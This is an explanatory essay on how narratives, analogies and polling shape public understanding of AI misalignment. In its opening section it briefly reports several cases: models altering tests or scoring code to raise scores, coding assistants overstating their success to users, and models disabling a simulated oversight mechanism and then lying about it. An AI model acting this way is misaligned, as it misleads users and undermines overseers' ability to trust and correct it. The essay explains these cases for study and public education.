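# How stories, analogies and vivid examples shape what the public believes about AI misalignment

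## What a mental model of AI misalignment is and how its change is measured

AI misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Most people learn about it from films, news items, talks and online videos rather than technical papers. These explain it with stories, vivid examples and analogies, such as a genie that grants a wish as worded rather than as meant. Persuading people is different from giving them an accurate picture. A film could convince viewers to support regulation but leave them with a wrong idea of how AI systems fail.

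### Misalignment in an everyday case

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and staff looked for verbal tics. They found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in its answers, and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. OpenAI had trained Nerdy with an automatic score meant to favour a playful style, but in 76.2% of the datasets that staff later audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same problem without either word. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026.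 By then GPT-5.5 had started training on data with many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and staff had to add an instruction against them to Codex, the company's coding tool.

Misalignment takes several forms, and three of them matter most for public explanation.

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on a task without achieving the task's purpose. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by an independent group that evaluates AI models, describes models that raised their scores on programming tasks by altering the tests or the scoring code. Reward hacking also happens outside evaluations. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an analysis of real coding sessions in which assistants overstated their success to users.

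In goal misgeneralisation, a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the coin's old location.

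An AI system is deceptive when its behaviour systematically gives others false beliefs, including about its own aims and actions. In one laboratory test, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when confronted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception by outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about inner experience, so "deliberate" is only a convenient word for such cases.

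The goblins involved no deception. They look like reward hacking at first, since creature words earned points that the designers meant to give for wit, and more like a failure of generalisation later, when the habit appeared where it wasn't rewarded. Real cases are often mixed like this, and short explanations tend to oversimplify them. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the subject, uses two students to distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation. One copies homework for a good grade, while the other has made "getting an A+" a goal in itself and cheats on the final exam to get one. The comparison is memorable, but both students are dishonest, whereas the agent that missed the coin did not cheat.

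### Mental models: the thermostat study

A mental model is the picture of how something works that a person uses to explain events, predict outcomes and choose remedies. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan and found two mental models of the household thermostat. In the "feedback theory", the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. The furnace runs at a single rate, so a higher setting makes it run longer, not hotter. In the "valve theory", the dial works like a tap, and turning it further releases more heat per minute. Heating engineers accept the feedback theory as a simplification and reject the valve theory.

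People with these different pictures of a thermostat behave differently in a cold house. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the dial to a gas pedal and said he might turn it up high to get a lot of hot air out fast, then turn it down. If the furnace produces heat at only one rate, turning the dial higher doesn't bring the air to the desired temperature any sooner. Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats, but he could explain his own, predict what it would do, and name other devices that he thought worked the same way, such as electric mixers and faucets.

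Of the 12 people in the focused interviews, two gave the valve theory in full and at least three more gave part of it. Kempton also drew on a Welsh study, in which 62% of the residents interviewed thought a higher setting would warm a cold house quicker, and a survey of 43 college students. He estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the theory. These samples are small, and the evidence linking the theory to behaviour is limited. Kempton had two years of hourly thermostat records from 26 New Jersey homes, and one home showed the constant adjustments expected of someone who held the theory. But he could not interview those households, and he concedes that a family disagreement over the temperature could produce the same pattern.

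The valve theory is wrong but often works. For example, it correctly predicts that a lower setting at night saves fuel. One woman's husband, reasoning from the more accurate feedback theory, wrongly argued that reheating the house in the morning would use up the fuel saved. He didn't know that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. Kempton therefore judges folk theories partly by the decisions they support. He adds that a person with the feedback theory can reach the expert's view by adding detail, whereas a person with the valve theory has to start again, a consideration that applies to any simplified explanation.

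Such pictures are also hard to change. When questioned, Bill worked out a partial feedback theory to explain his parents' self-regulating furnace. Seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to using the dial as before. Three people told Kempton they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a spouse out of turning up the heat to warm the house faster. He suggests they failed because they were correcting one belief when they needed to replace a whole theory.

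A person's mental model of AI misalignment also shapes the remedy they favor. Someone who thinks a misaligned system has misunderstood its instructions will ask for clearer ones, while someone who thinks the problem comes from training would look at what the training rewards. In METR's figures, which Rogero reproduces, adding instructions did not reduce reward hacking. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended.

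### The mental-models method of risk communication

*Risk Communication*, by Morgan, Fischhoff, Bostrom and Atman, describes how to write messages about hazards, starting from how people already picture them. The steps are easy to apply to misalignment.

1. Draw the expert model. Specialists chart the factors behind a risk, with an arrow from each factor to whatever it affects (an "influence diagram"). For misalignment, the chart might run from the measure used in training, to the behaviour that scores well on it, to the tests that could catch that behaviour and the places where it could do harm.
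2. Interview lay people with open questions, so that they can bring up beliefs that no researcher would have thought to put in a questionnaire. A questionnaire to a larger sample then shows how common each belief is.
3. Compare the beliefs with the chart and pick out the gaps that matter for decisions. Few voters need to know what a neural network's weights are. Whether a developer can simply tell a system to behave matters a good deal more.
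4. Write the message to fill those gaps.
5. Test it on members of the audience, and revise it.

The third step follows a rule from the chapter *Our Mental Models Approach* (2012) that a message must focus on "the things that people need to know but do not already." Morgan and colleagues remark that risk communicators break this rule remarkably often. Experts are most tempted to skip the fifth step, testing the message. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, 2023, in *Issues in Science and Technology*) cites a robust finding that people, including scientists, overestimate how well they understand one another, and do so more when their backgrounds differ more. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff argue that communicators can know how well a message works only by checking how people interpret it. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, who apply the method to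 climate change, also say that a good message must be tested, as well as truthful, brief, relevant and clear.

The method compares people's mental models with an expert model, but experts on misalignment agree on only parts of that model. Researchers can show how a badly chosen reward produces unwanted behavior. They do not agree on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the likelihood, nature and timing of that risk uncertain. A study can therefore score people's answers about how reward hacking arises as right or wrong, but not their estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

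### Story, analogy, vivid example, frame

The same failure can reach the public in at least four forms. Here are ChatGPT's goblins in each of them:

- *Story*, a sequence of events with agents, causes and outcomes. Engineers want a playful chatbot, and reward it for playfulness. Goblins creep into its answers. Months later the staff find the cause and remove the reward, only to discover that the next model has already picked up the habit.
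- *Analogy*, which carries relations from a familiar thing over to an unfamiliar one. A restaurant owner tips the waiters for jokes at children's parties, and before long they are joking with the mourners at a funeral lunch. What carries over is the relation between reward and habit, not any likeness between a waiter and a chatbot. (Bill's gas pedal resembles a thermostat in the same limited sense.)
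- *Vivid example*, a concrete and emotionally striking single case, real or imagined. An imagined one: a man asks ChatGPT for help with his father's eulogy, and the draft calls the cancer "a stubborn little goblin".
- *Frame*, the aspect of an issue that a message puts forward. Under a product-quality frame, the goblins are an annoyance to customers. Under a control frame, a leading AI company took months to find out what it had taught its own model. The facts are the same.

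Writers often mix these forms; a story could open with the eulogy and close with the control frame. But if an experiment changes several forms at once, nobody can tell which one caused the effect. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies of one question) and treated narrative, metaphor, vividness and framing separately. But their "framing" covers only whether a message stresses gains or losses, which is narrower than the choice between stressing, say, jobs and extinction.

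### Five outcomes that can move separately

Researchers can measure five effects of a message. Comprehension is whether people can explain how a failure arises or predict a new one. Perceived likelihood is how probable they think the harm is, and concern is how much it worries them. Policy support is approval of a specific measure, such as compulsory testing before release. Action is what people do, such as donating, signing a petition or writing to a legislator. Of the five, comprehension is the most direct measure of whether a person's mental model is accurate. One way to assess it is to have people diagram their thinking. In *RiskLens* (2026), a study of a tool for assessing AI risks, participants diagrammed how they would judge a product's risks, once before using the tool and once after.

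The five do not always rise and fall together, as a very large experiment on climate change shows. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most (2.3 points on a 100-point scale), while writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most (2.6 points). Stirring up negative emotions raised willingness to share information online the most (12.1%), but it seemed to lower policy support among people who began with low or moderate belief. None of the 11 led people to do more of a tedious number-checking task that paid for real trees, and several appeared to reduce it. Fatigue may be part of the reason, since the interventions that lowered tree planting took the longest.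 Five others showed a positive effect after an adjustment for time spent.

Warnings about AI can likewise produce one expected change but not another. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 participants a set of cards on the risks of using chatbots for health information. Trust in chatbots fell. The researchers had also expected people to become more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, but their confidence did not rise and, if anything, fell slightly.

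### Control groups and effect sizes

Suppose that 40% of an audience worries about misalignment before a film and 50% after it. The film may have caused the increase, but so may a news story that broke in between, the first questionnaire prompting people to think about the subject, or people guessing what answer the researchers wanted. A randomised control group helps separate the film's effect from these others. Researchers randomly assign people to watch either the film or something unrelated, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, and both groups answer the same questions in the same week. If worry in the control group rises from 40% to 47%, the film accounts for only about 3 of the 10 points.

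Participants in Vlasceanu and colleagues' experiment earned 333,333 trees in the tree-planting task, but no intervention group did better than the control group, which had read a passage from a literary text. Without that comparison, the interventions would have looked very successful.

The question a study answers also depends on what its control group sees. Zhou and colleagues' baseline group saw the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes, so their result is the effect of the cards beyond that of a disclaimer. A study that compares people who get a story with people who get no message tests whether the story has any effect. Comparing the story with a plain account of the same subject tests whether the story form adds anything, which is what a writer choosing between the two needs to know. O'Keefe and Hoeken include only comparisons of one message with another.

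Studies use different questions and scales, so researchers convert their results into effect sizes. One effect size, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, trust in chatbots averaged 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline group and 2.73 among those who saw the cards, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Dividing the difference of 0.40 by 0.9 gives a *d* of about 0.44 (they report −0.45, which is negative because trust fell). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the card group will trust chatbots less than a random person from the baseline group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the cards had no effect.

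The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size, *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), so a small *r* is about half the matching *d*. For example, an *r* of 0.10 corresponds to a *d* of 0.20. O'Keefe and Hoeken compared narrative with non-narrative messages and found an average *r* of 0.067 over 34 comparisons. If half of all readers end up persuaded, this means that about 53 in 100 are persuaded with the story and 47 in 100 without it. Here *r* measures only the difference between the two messages, so both may work well or neither may.

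The effect of using a narrative also varies considerably between studies. The 95% confidence interval, where the true average effect plausibly lies, runs from 0.028 to 0.105 and excludes zero. The 95% prediction interval, where the effect found by the next similar study is likely to fall, runs from −0.107 to 0.237, which includes results where the plain version is more persuasive. Of the 30 message choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken examined, 28 have a prediction interval that includes zero. A writer who chooses a story can therefore expect a small persuasive advantage on average, but not in every case. O'Keefe and Hoeken included only meta-analyses of belief, attitude, intention or behaviour, so these figures don't measure whether readers understood how anything works.

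## What surveys and interviews show people already believe

Anyone explaining AI misalignment to the public has to work with what people already believe about AI. Researchers have studied these beliefs by collecting metaphors, giving quizzes, interviewing experts and running opinion polls. Most of the evidence is American, and most of it concerns AI in general, so applying it to misalignment takes some inference.

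### What people compare AI to

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." in their own words, with the best metaphor for how AI works. They told participants that accuracy was not the point. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 people a month for 12 months through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each month's group closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. After the researchers excluded some answers, including 276 that appeared to be written by ChatGPT, 11,790 metaphors remained.

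To group the metaphors, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program to put those with similar numbers together. This sorted about 80% of the metaphors into 50 groups. The researchers then merged the groups by theme, discussing them until they agreed on 20 themes. For example, they put metaphors about chefs combining ingredients and people "stringing together ideas" under "synthesizer". Finally, they added each leftover metaphor to the nearest theme if it was close enough. The 20 themes therefore partly reflect the researchers' judgement.

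People compared AI to many different things, most often a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant, a robot and a computer. Very few chose something plainly hostile, and only 57 people (0.5%) compared it to a thief.

The genie theme, which also included wizards and fortune-tellers, accounted for 4% of the metaphors. Cheng and colleagues observe that these participants focused on abilities that seemed magical. One wrote that a genie "can create positive and negative things", which is a different idea from a wish that goes wrong because of its wording. Someone who mentions a genie when explaining AI misalignment can't assume that the audience will think of a badly worded wish.

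A few answers came closer to describing how misalignment arises. One person compared AI to a dog that learns tricks because its owner rewards it, which is roughly how ChatGPT picked up its habit of mentioning goblins. But only 2% of the metaphors compared AI to an animal, and some of those were about tame wolves that might turn dangerous.

During the study, the share of metaphors that treated AI as humanlike rose by 34%. People more often compared AI to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines. The metaphors also implied more warmth and 8% less competence.

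Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the metaphors helped predict people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. Demographics, current use of AI and the month of the survey explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 themes explained another 3%, and scores for each metaphor's warmth, competence and human-likeness explained a further 6%. The pattern was similar for willingness to use AI. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

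The metaphor a person uses for AI only weakly predicts how much they trust it. Thinking of AI as a friend may make people trust it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to call it a friend. Cheng and colleagues rule out causal conclusions for this reason, and add that answering the metaphor question first may have influenced the later answers. Their survey measured trust and adoption rather than fear, so it doesn't show whether any metaphor is linked to worry about misalignment.

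### What people think happens inside

Most people surveyed by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, misunderstood how a chatbot produces its answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, reports that only 28% correctly said it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script.

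People who wrongly believe that a chatbot looks up its answers or follows a script would find misalignment hard to understand. They would attribute a bad answer to a bad database entry or to a line somebody wrote. Neither explanation accounts for behaviour that training produced and no developer wrote or wanted.

People also overestimate how well they understand AI. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026 for *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Of these, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but respondents got an average of 48% right when judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%, so using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people much about how they work.

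Interviews by the FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that studies how to explain social issues, had shown that the public "did not have a good grasp" of what AI is or how it functions. The institute had to deal with this before it could test any messages. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people first defined AI themselves. Some said it imitates human intelligence, some stressed that humans create it, and some called it a kind of computation. Others described a sentient being that acts on its own.

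Each participant then read one of five short definitions. The two that worked best described AI as a way of identifying patterns in large amounts of data, and one of these added that AI does not have awareness or consciousness "like humans do". Scores on nine statements about AI improved, and 21% of participants said their understanding had changed. However, every participant read a definition, so there was no control group, and FrameWorks can't rule out that people did better simply because they were answering the same questions a second time.

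The institute went on to run three online experiments with 7,867 adults. Participants read a short message, or nothing at all if they were in the control group, and then rated statements about AI. The messages concerned bias, such as the harm that systems trained on biased data can do to Black, Brown and low-income communities, and not misalignment. The main results were as follows:

- Describing the people who choose the data, design the system and monitor its results lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans, by about 4% in one version and 6% in another.
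- Comparing AI to an amplifier of society's biases lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by 4%, and raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by 3.6%.
- Comparing AI to an echo raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% when the message also said whose interests it echoes, namely those of powerful people. Without that addition, the rise was only 1.75%.
- The slogan "garbage in, garbage out", with an explanation of where biased data come from, also improved understanding of bias.

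These changes are modest, and the comparison makes them look more impressive than they are. The control group read nothing, so the experiments can't show whether "echo" or "amplify" works better than a plain account of the same facts. Some of the statements people rated were also close to the message they had just read. FrameWorks measured policy support too, but the figures it cites for its recommendations all concern beliefs about AI.

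The FrameWorks definition might get in the way of explaining misalignment. According to one message, AI can create meaningful results only through human design and interpretation. This corrects the idea that AI has an independent mind, but it could leave people unprepared for a coding assistant that rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass. The research is also fairly old. FrameWorks says the experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, although it describes refining messages for them in August 2023.

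### What experts think popular stories distort

In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars, from computer scientists to literature specialists, about the stories that shape public ideas of AI (*Expert views about missing AI narratives*, 2022). The scholars thought these stories tended to be extreme, with AI either solving every problem, sometimes as if by magic, or taking over the world or people's jobs. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

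Several of the scholars' complaints bear on misalignment. Popular stories give dangerous AI a humanlike body, though real systems are mostly software. One scholar expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator". Stories also tend to leave out the designers, programmers and operators, so the plot becomes a fight between humans and a machine, and no one is held responsible for how the machine came to behave that way. Another scholar suggested replacing the word "AI" with "software" to see whether a story still makes sense.

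One scientist blamed HAL's behaviour on "an error of specification", because the system put the outcome of the mission above the lives of the crew. This explanation is much closer to misalignment than the usual idea of an evil computer. Two people can watch the same film and explain what went wrong differently, and asking whether the film frightened them would not reveal that.

The scholars wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as sorting post or managing supply chains. Many also wanted less attention to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), which almost all of them thought belonged in fiction. Their advice on superintelligence is outdated. One insisted that no AI system could do "anything like what most humans can do", which was defensible in 2020 but isn't now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as a serious but uncertain risk,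 so telling people that it only happens in films would mislead them.

Chubb and colleagues recorded what experts believed the public had absorbed from films and the media, without interviewing the public. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff warn that experts overestimate how well they understand other people.

### How many people say they are worried

In September 2026, prominent public warnings about AI prompted a burst of polling. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of US adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned when asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

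Other polls that autumn had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports on an early October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64% said the pace of AI development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

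Headlines sometimes made people sound more frightened than their answers did. A person can think a risk is moderate without being terrified. In mid-September, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams, apparently covering the same poll, used the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore's (2026) article on a Politico poll had an even stronger headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

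Much of this worry existed before September. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported in October 2025 that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in its development until it was proven safe. YouGov (2025) also found that concern about AI ending the human race was rising that year.

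Some opinions hardly changed. In Quinnipiac's poll of March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% did in September.

### How the question changes the answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. They took place between March and October 2026, with samples of 1,320 to 3,488 adults. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one.

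The share of Americans who were positive about AI depended heavily on the question. When Pew asked 3,488 adults in June whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited, 52% said more concerned, 9% said more excited, and 37% chose the middle option. When Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. The negative shares were almost the same, but a writer could truthfully report either 9% or 34% of Americans as positive about AI.

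Roser includes only surveys that choose people at random, for instance by dialling random telephone numbers. He leaves out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be very inaccurate. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. Cheng and colleagues, FrameWorks and the Rutgers researchers all used opt-in samples, so their percentages are less certain than Pew's, even where the sample matches the population in age or education.

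Questions about extinction can also group together people with very different estimates of the risk. Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of ending humanity will probably say they are concerned, but so may someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and thinks that is far too high. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" makes it easy for both to agree. When *The Argument*, a US magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026 whether human extinction because of AI was likely, only 27% said it was. The two polls differ in date and sample, but the wording probably accounts for much of the gap between this figure and Quinnipiac's 73%.

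Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6% of the same voters named AI as one of their top two political issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off that list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

"Don't care" is too strong, since people care about many things that wouldn't fit on a list of two. Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Some voters may also be answering a question they had never considered before the pollster asked it. In either case, high stated concern doesn't show that people will act on it.

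### Different fears behind the same answer

Suppose three people tell a pollster that AI could destroy humanity. One pictures robots that come to hate their makers. Another is thinking of a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus. The third has read about reward hacking and imagines a powerful system pursuing a badly chosen target. Their answers count as agreement in the poll, but they hold different mental models and would choose different remedies. The person worried about terrorists might want to restrict who can use the most capable models, which would not address the problem of a badly chosen target.

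In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse therefore worries more Americans than misalignment does, at least when they have to pick one. The 33% may include people who imagine a conscious machine bent on revenge, since the question didn't specify why an agent would do harm.

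The word "control" is just as ambiguous. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Safety researchers usually take this to mean that people can correct a system or shut it down. Others may take it to mean that a human makes the important decisions. Fewer than one in ten people in the Rutgers survey would let AI make final decisions on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

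"Human control" also doesn't specify which humans are in charge. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts those leaders may think an AI system is out of control even if it obeys its maker perfectly. A warning that "we could lose control of AI" could make one listener think of runaway software and another of an unaccountable company or government. Anyone explaining the risk can avoid this ambiguity by saying who would lose control, and over what.

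### Where the beliefs come from

Surveys are poor at showing why people believe what they do. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Better public understanding of AI seems an unlikely cause of the rise, because it would probably have raised concern among conservatives too.

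The Rutgers surveys show an even sharper reversal. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while the overall level stayed at about 46%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so party loyalty is a plausible cause, though the surveys can't prove it. People can change their attitude to AI a good deal without learning anything new about how it works.

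The same difficulty affects any claim that stories shape beliefs. If fans of *The Terminator* worried more about AI than other people, the film might have frightened them, or anxious people might enjoy that kind of film.

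## Experiments on whether stories persuade better than plain information

Fans of *The Terminator* may have been anxious about AI before they saw the film. Random assignment avoids this problem because anxious people are equally likely to end up in either group. Researchers have run many randomised experiments on stories, but most concern health or prejudice, so applying their results to AI misalignment requires some justification.

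### How a story could change someone's mind

In *Stories in Action*, Walsh, Vaida and colleagues (2023) give an example of a text that is barely a story, although it has a character, a goal and a cause: a man runs out of milk and goes to the shop. When they add a frightened cashier and an armed robbery, the reader starts to wonder what the man will do.

Psychologists call this kind of absorption *transportation*. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed in 2000 that the more a story absorbs people's thoughts and feelings, the more they come to share the beliefs it conveys. They argued that following the plot takes up the working memory people would need to examine the story's arguments, so weak arguments should persuade almost as well as strong ones. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) cites later work that contradicts this prediction. Stories with strong arguments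 persuaded people more than stories with weak ones, especially people who were sceptical at the start.

A second proposed mechanism is identification, which means taking on a character's point of view. Viewers may copy a character they identify with, or enjoy the experience too much to want to criticise it. Researchers measure identification with questionnaires. Nera and colleagues used one with 13 statements about whether viewers understood the character, shared the character's feelings, and felt as if they had become the character.

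Counterarguing means objecting to a message in one's head. In Michael Slater and Donna Rouner's model, people do this less when a story absorbs them and they don't notice that it is meant to persuade them. Nera and colleagues measured counterarguing by asking viewers whether they had found the characters' theory "ludicrous" while watching. A weakness of this measure is that someone who reports few objections may have already agreed with the theory before watching.

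Walsh and colleagues add that stories contain causal models, which people use to make sense of the world. This mechanism matters most for whether an audience ends up with an accurate picture. Readers could learn from a story about OpenAI's goblins that rewarding one habit may produce another. They would learn a different cause from a story about a computer that comes to hate its makers, which might be just as absorbing.

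### Why agreement among absorbed viewers proves little

If the viewers most absorbed in a film also agree with it most, absorption may have persuaded them, or the film may have been more absorbing to people who already agreed with it. Nera and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate these explanations.

In the first, 78 Belgian adults watched a 44-minute episode of *The X-Files* online, in which a secret elite uses alien technology in a plot to take over the United States. Some participants, chosen by the last digit of their phone number, rated three conspiracy claims after watching. The others, who served as the control group, rated them beforehand. The researchers expected the episode to raise belief, but on a seven-point scale belief averaged 4.35 among those who had watched and 4.83 in the control group. The gap was small enough to be due to chance.

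The second experiment tested whether the episode had really reduced belief in conspiracy theories. This time, 166 British adults read a summary and watched only the last eight minutes. Belief did not differ between the groups.

Yet belief was correlated with absorption in the first experiment. People who paid closer attention to the episode believed its claims more (*r* = 0.35), as did people who identified more with a character (*r* = 0.23). These figures include the control group, which stated its beliefs before watching. The link between identification and belief was not detectably stronger among people who watched first. In the second experiment, people more prone to believe in conspiracies enjoyed the episode more, mainly because they found it more plausible and coherent, and they argued with it less. Existing beliefs apparently shaped how people watched, so the correlations are weak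 evidence of persuasion.

A better test would vary absorption itself, for instance by distracting some readers, and check whether their beliefs differ from those of other readers. Even if absorption does change beliefs, a writer can't simply decide that readers will be absorbed. O'Keefe and Hoeken left absorption, which researchers call transportation, out of their review because it is a psychological state rather than a feature of a message.

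Combining both experiments, Nera and colleagues calculated that the data favoured no effect over a positive effect by 20 to 1. This is strong evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. They had planned the second experiment to detect a *d* of 0.4, which is larger than most of the average effects of stories reported below. Viewers also saw only a single episode, which they had good reason to dismiss. An older study found that Oliver Stone's film *JFK*, which he presented as careful journalism, did affect beliefs about Kennedy's assassination. Nera and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the episode featured aliens. If so, people might also enjoy a film about killer robots without believing it.

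### Stories compared with silence

Most stories persuade better than the X-Files episode did when the alternative is no message. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled experiments in which the control group received either nothing or something unrelated. The average *r* was 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, although only five studies measured behaviour. An *r* of 0.17 is a *d* of about 0.35, which means that about 60% of the time, a random person who got the story would hold the belief more strongly than a random person who didn't.

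*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), a newer review, covers only films, television, radio and podcasts. It includes 63 comparisons between a story and either no message or an unrelated one. On average, the stories moved people 0.24 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.33. Programmes made to entertain were as persuasive as those made to educate.

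Two details suggest that this average overstates the effect of a film released to the public. The effect was 0.32 in laboratory experiments but 0.11 in field experiments, where people watched or listened in more natural conditions, and the interval for the field experiments included zero. Also, when the original researchers had not predicted a direction, Rahmani and colleagues counted the effect as positive whichever way it went, which can only raise the average.

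The effects seemed to last more than a day but weaken. Almost every study that questioned people both straight after the story and more than a day later found a smaller effect the second time. Across all the studies, the effect averaged 0.27 straight after the story and 0.20 when researchers waited more than a day. That difference could be due to chance, and the two averages come mostly from different studies, with different stories and audiences.

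Stories may be less effective at changing which issues people think are important. Only four of the studies measured how much priority people gave an issue, and their average effect was 0.16, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.46. This is a serious gap for anyone explaining AI risk, because many voters in the poll that Jain analysed already thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues.

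### Stories compared with other messages

A trial that compares people who got a story with people who got nothing can't show that stories persuade better than plain information, because a leaflet might also do better than nothing. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025) covers 39 trials of health advice in entertaining forms such as soap operas, comics and theatre. The average effect was 0.60 against groups that got nothing, but 0.19 against groups that got something else, such as plain information.

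The advantage appears smaller for stories in particular. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) pooled 25 studies that compared stories with non-narrative health messages and found an average effect of *r* = 0.063 in favor of stories.

Shen and colleagues found that stories had a reliable effect in audio and video but not in print. When O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed the same data with their own method, the average effect in print was 0.055 and did differ reliably from zero. The effect in print is small in both analyses, and whether it is statistically reliable depends on the method, so these findings don't show that a writer should make a film instead.

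Stories may have no advantage over statistics. Allen and Preiss compared the two in a 1997 meta-analysis. O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalyzed 16 of the comparisons from that meta-analysis and found statistics slightly more persuasive (*r* = 0.044), but the confidence interval included zero. This is compatible with Shen and colleagues' result, since a non-narrative message may contain no statistics.

Whether stories persuade better may also depend on which outcome is measured. Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, concluded that statistics are better at changing beliefs and attitudes, while stories are better at changing intentions, which they reason depend more on feeling. Doré and colleagues did not find this pattern, although they studied entertainment programmes rather than short pieces of evidence.

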